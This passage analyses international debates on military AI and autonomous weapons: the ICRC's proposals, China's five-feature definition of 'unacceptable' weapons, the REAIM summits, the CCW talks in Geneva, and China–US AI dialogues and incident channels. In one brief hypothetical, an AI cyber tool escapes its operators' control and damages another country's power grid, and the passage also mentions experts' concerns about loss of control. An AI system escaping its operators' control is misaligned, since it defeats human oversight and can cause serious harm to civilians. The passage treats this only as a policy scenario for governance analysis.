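According to CISS, Angelet and Gordon both wanted a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons, and Gordon also wanted strict regulation of semi-autonomous ones. Neither seems to have defined these terms, although the definition determines what a ban would cover. Under the ICRC's broad definition, warships already carry autonomous weapons, such as guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor supervises. A ban on everything that fits this definition would outlaw those guns.

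The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The rest could be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians, with limits on how long and how widely they operate. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the joint appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric does not call for a blanket ban.

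According to the CISS summary, Angelet introduced the EU's approach of "banning" lethal autonomous weapons, with a system of tiers for semi-autonomous ones. This is misleading, because the EU has no such law. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits some uses, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament has called for a ban, but its resolutions do not bind the member states. In the ICRC's account, Angelet cited the Act and said that its human-centric approach must extend to military AI, which implies that the Act does not already cover weapons. CISS probably conflated the Act with the treaty that Angelet hoped for.

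A treaty on autonomous weapons is not close. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted a draft from the UN talks in Geneva as a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027, although it contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the limit to targets that are military by nature. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states at those talks failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. In the Tsinghua lecture, Geiss had already called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now and suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

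Human control had the widest support. In 2025 many participants held that humans should keep control of life-and-death decisions, and in 2026 "meaningful human control" was a recurring theme. The phrase is popular partly because it leaves open what the person must do. Benjamin Ang wanted a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each strike. Ang's reasons were practical: biased data, poor cybersecurity and the difficulty of classifying targets. But Zeng's warning about operators who supervise more drones than they can follow applies to this remedy too, because one person cannot seriously examine fifty strikes a minute. Under the ICRC's limits on targets, area and time, a commander exercises much of the control earlier, when there is still time to think, and someone must be able to switch the weapon off.

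Fang called for stronger technical safeguards. The summary gives no examples, but they might include protection against jamming or a mechanism that disables a drone when it loses contact. Such measures would reduce accidents, and armies have their own reasons to adopt them, such as preventing the enemy from taking over their drones. They would still leave armies free to decide whom the weapons may attack. The ICRC considers such features necessary in some cases but not sufficient to satisfy the duty of precaution.

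No Chinese speaker is recorded as endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons at either panel. Xiao called for inclusive regulatory mechanisms, Zeng for human responsibility and aligned rules, Fang for safeguards, and Qi for international cooperation. For 2025, the record is fairly good evidence that none of them endorsed a ban, because CISS recorded Angelet's and Gordon's calls for one and would hardly have left out a call by its own deputy director. The evidence is weaker for 2026, because the only account of that panel is the ICRC's, and the ICRC's summary of the 2025 panel did not mention Angelet's or Gordon's call for a ban.

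Official policy does not fully explain the Chinese speakers' reticence. China's government proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, and the ICRC saw parallels with its own proposals in 2023. A Chinese speaker could therefore have backed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without contradicting government policy.

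## How do these discussions compare with REAIM, the UN debates and China–US talks?

Speakers at the World Peace Forum only have to say what they favour. Governments discussing the same questions elsewhere have had to endorse texts or refuse to, so their positions are easier to test.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. These summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and are separate from the AI safety summits. More than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the non-binding "call to action" that closed the Hague meeting.

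Some Chinese experts were wary from the start. In a report that CISS published a month after the summit in The Hague, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) noted that officials there talked much more about regulating how armies behave than about limiting weapons. They offered three possible reasons: nobody had defined which weapons to limit, the leading powers wanted to secure their advantage first, and whoever builds a framework for "responsible AI" early gets to shape the rules. They accused the United States of using the summit to present itself as the model. The United States had launched its own declaration on responsible military AI there. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not.

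China took part in the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its final "Blueprint for Action". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) counts 61 endorsements, while the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts 63. According to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), in the same yearbook, the blueprint lists 20 non-binding actions and covers software that advises commanders as well as weapons. Its principles include human responsibility, "appropriate human involvement" and the ability to trace how an AI system reached its output.

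Observers have guessed at the reasons for China's refusal. One guess is that China wants to put AI into its armed forces quickly and without outside restrictions, especially while American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Another is that it prefers rules made at the United Nations to rules it sees as Western. At the ministers' round table in Seoul, China pointed out that it had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

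China's response to a UN resolution in December 2024 gives some support to the second explanation. The Netherlands and South Korea took the blueprint's ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted them as resolution 79/239, and China neither voted against it nor abstained. But the resolution left out the blueprint's reference to weapons of mass destruction, which China may have disliked. Neither text is binding, so a government that wanted to avoid restrictions could also have accepted both.

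Chinese experts did take part in Seoul. CISS organised a session there on military AI, with participants from Peking University, the American AI company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (CISS, 2024).

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and that China and the United States declined to. Support for even a non-binding list of principles has therefore shrunk since 2023. This is a bad sign for the independent body Christian Bessiere proposed at the 2025 forum, because governments would follow its advice voluntarily.

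### The Geneva talks and China's definition

The treaty that Bruno Angelet and Gregory Gordon called for in 2025 would most naturally be negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 agreement restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a group of government experts. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

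Many states favour a two-tier protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they have not agreed on what belongs in either tier. According to Palayer and Bruun, Russia and Türkiye insisted on a definition before any discussion of rules, while most other states thought a working description was enough. New Zealand, Pakistan and others wanted to keep these weapons away from civilians and to forbid their use against people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom replied that whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances.

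Xiao Qian's point at the forum about black boxes is also in dispute in Geneva. The ICRC, Austria, Mexico and Pakistan argued that a weapon would break the law if nobody could explain its behaviour or trace it to a responsible person. The United States disagreed, arguing that the law requires a lawful result and that explaining the machine is only one way to achieve it.

China told the Geneva talks in April 2018 that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a working paper of 2022 it listed five features of the "unacceptable" weapons that it wants to ban:

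- they carry enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expect

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it has to remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

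China presumably means that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If lethality alone were enough, every rifle would qualify. A drone might patrol a stretch of front for six hours, search for human body heat and attack anything that matches, while an operator far behind the lines can recall it by radio. It is lethal and selects its targets without human approval, but it falls outside China's category of unacceptable weapons because the operator can stop it and its software never changes. The ICRC would ban this drone because it targets people.

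The drone might still come under China's second tier, where a strict reading of "human control" could prohibit it. China has not said how much the operator would have to know about each target. The ban itself would restrict armies very little, because few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target, and such a weapon is already unlawful. The best argument for the Chinese definition is that states reluctant to accept anything broader might sign it, and that it covers self-modifying weapons before anyone has built them.

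Calls at the forum for a ban are hard to compare with Chinese policy, because a Chinese diplomat could agree to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, the term Angelet and Gordon used, and still mean a class of weapons that hardly exists.

The experts' mandate ran until the CCW's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026. António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted only about a dozen states against a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The campaign counts 130 states in favour worldwide. Halfway through the conference, it announced that 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

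The UN talks required consensus, so any one of the dozen opponents could block a stronger result. The 128 parties agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

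Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, as was done with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and would probably get a stricter text. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the mine ban, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out the armies that matter most.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

Resolution 79/239 covers military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. The General Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. Russia objected, among other things, that the resolution would split up the UN's work and that it reflected the views of a small group of states.

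The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' opinions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the fullest recent statement of the country's position on military AI. China argues that people must always bear final responsibility and that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It asks all countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also wants armies to assess risks in advance and train their personnel, and it calls for a testing system based on levels of risk and a larger role for the UN.

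Much of this matches what Chinese speakers said at the forum. Zeng Yi insisted on human responsibility in 2025, and Fang Yong's 2026 call for technical safeguards would fit the submission's aim of making AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

The submission is much less specific than what the forum's foreign speakers wanted. It includes no call for a binding treaty on military AI, and it leaves each country to write its own laws "based on their national conditions". China does not say which weapons are "relevant" or how anyone could check that a rival had given up the search for absolute advantage. The lack of a way to check is a serious gap because an army can't easily prove what its software does without showing it to an opponent.

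In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, summarized China's position in four principles before the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported the speech. "Differentiated regulation" is close to Qi Haixia's suggestion at the forum that July to treat different types of AI weapon differently. It also fits the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

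The UN held informal consultations on military AI in mid-June 2026. Arms Control Today described a UN meeting, probably part of these consultations, where many participants worried about the speed of decisions. Robin Geiss of UNIDIR briefed Chinese experts on the outcome of the consultations at the CISS seminar on 1 July, the day after he gave a lecture. Neither event was part of the forum. Yang reported that, at the lecture, Geiss wished China and the United States would take up the proposed moratorium. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese army, said the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. This is blunter than the official line, which stresses broad participation.

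### Official talks between China and the United States

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI's risks and how to govern it. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve.

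The firmest result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the order to launch, but not the use of AI in systems that detect an incoming attack.

Under President Donald Trump, China and the United States spoke of cooperation on AI after a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025, and agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. The first exchange took place in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so AI was at first discussed alongside tariffs and investment.

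During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, China and the United States agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

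The incident channel addresses unintended escalation, a danger that Xiao described at the forum in 2025. Suppose an AI program built to probe networks for weaknesses escapes its operators' control and damages a power grid in the other country. The government responsible could quickly call to explain that this was an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing, so the channel works only if the caller can offer some proof, such as technical logs. The other government also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon.

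The Chinese and US governments use different names for their talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), because the Trump administration now says "super intelligence" where others say AI. Zeng's warning at the forum used the term in its narrower sense.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes several widely different versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include every target a drone selects. In another, "no major military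 operation should be launched without a human being involved", so a general could order an offensive and let AI decide each strike.

The narrower version would change almost nothing, since no army is known to let software start a war. Even the broader version requires only involvement, which a purely formal approval would satisfy. This is also only the American account. Until the two governments publish a common text, it is best to treat the agreement as a statement of intent.

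In the remarks Reuters reported, Bessent does not mention the round of AI talks due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The unofficial dialogue between CISS and Brookings

CISS and Brookings have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, in which experts and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, while the Chinese and US governments held only one official meeting devoted to AI under Biden.

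According to CISS (2023), more than 30 people took part in the eighth round, in Milan in September 2023. They compared definitions of basic AI terms and then worked through military scenarios, one of them involving swarms of different kinds of drone. Colin Kahl, until recently the US under secretary of defense for policy, gave a speech. Although the talks are unofficial, Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, helped to close the meeting.

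David Edelman, an American participant and former official, argued in the Brookings conversation that governments can disown whatever such a group proposes. That lets the experts try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not safely raise. Edelman added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions of one problem. The weakness of this arrangement is that governments can also ignore the results.

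The participants want fairly modest steps. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao asks for more expert talks on frontier AI, joint discussion of how to test models, measures to build confidence in military AI, and better communication about major incidents. Xiao worries most about AI that helps people carry out cyber attacks or misuse biology. Hass and Edelman named the same two dangers, and Hass wanted officials to settle the agenda properly before they meet.

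Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, concentrates on nuclear weapons. Sun wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control, and perhaps to extend it to other strategic weapons. But Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and thinks the two sides should also consider the benefits of using AI there. This is hard to reconcile with the broad agreement Geiss described on keeping AI out of such systems, unless states agree only that a machine must not give the order to use nuclear weapons.

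Sun advises against rushing into substantive talks on other military questions, because neither side will reveal much about its most sensitive systems. Xiao's confidence-building measures would require at least some openness about them. The two proposals are compatible if the first measures reveal little, as advance notice of a large drone exercise would.

Xiao says these experts have also discussed loss of control over AI and its use in biological attacks. The published accounts of the forum contain one clear warning about loss of control, from Zeng, and nothing on biological attacks. A private meeting of thirty specialists can go further than a panel with journalists in the room.

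### The 2026 panel on China and the United States

The forum held a panel on "China–U.S. Relations and International Stability" in July 2026, chaired by CISS's director, Da Wei. The organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *Beyond Bilateral Rivalry* (2026), mentions AI once. It reports that Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Yu Tiejun of Peking University saw a shift towards dialogue and cooperation in several fields, including AI, financial governance, arms control and crisis management. It includes no argument about AI from any speaker. The panel may have discussed AI at more length, but there is no evidence that it did.

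By 2026 Wu was describing dialogue on AI as part of a shared agenda, whereas two years earlier Wu had counted it among the American concerns that China had tried to accommodate.

Clifford Kupchan of Eurasia Group was more cautious, arguing that the two countries' recent progress had been in guardrails and conflict prevention and had not widened their cooperation. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said that China stresses cooperation when it speaks of "constructive strategic stability", while the United States cares more about managing risks and preventing crises. The September agreements fit Kupchan's description better than Wu's and Yu's. An incident channel and military crisis communications help two rivals avoid an accidental war, but they do not require either to slow down or share what it has built.
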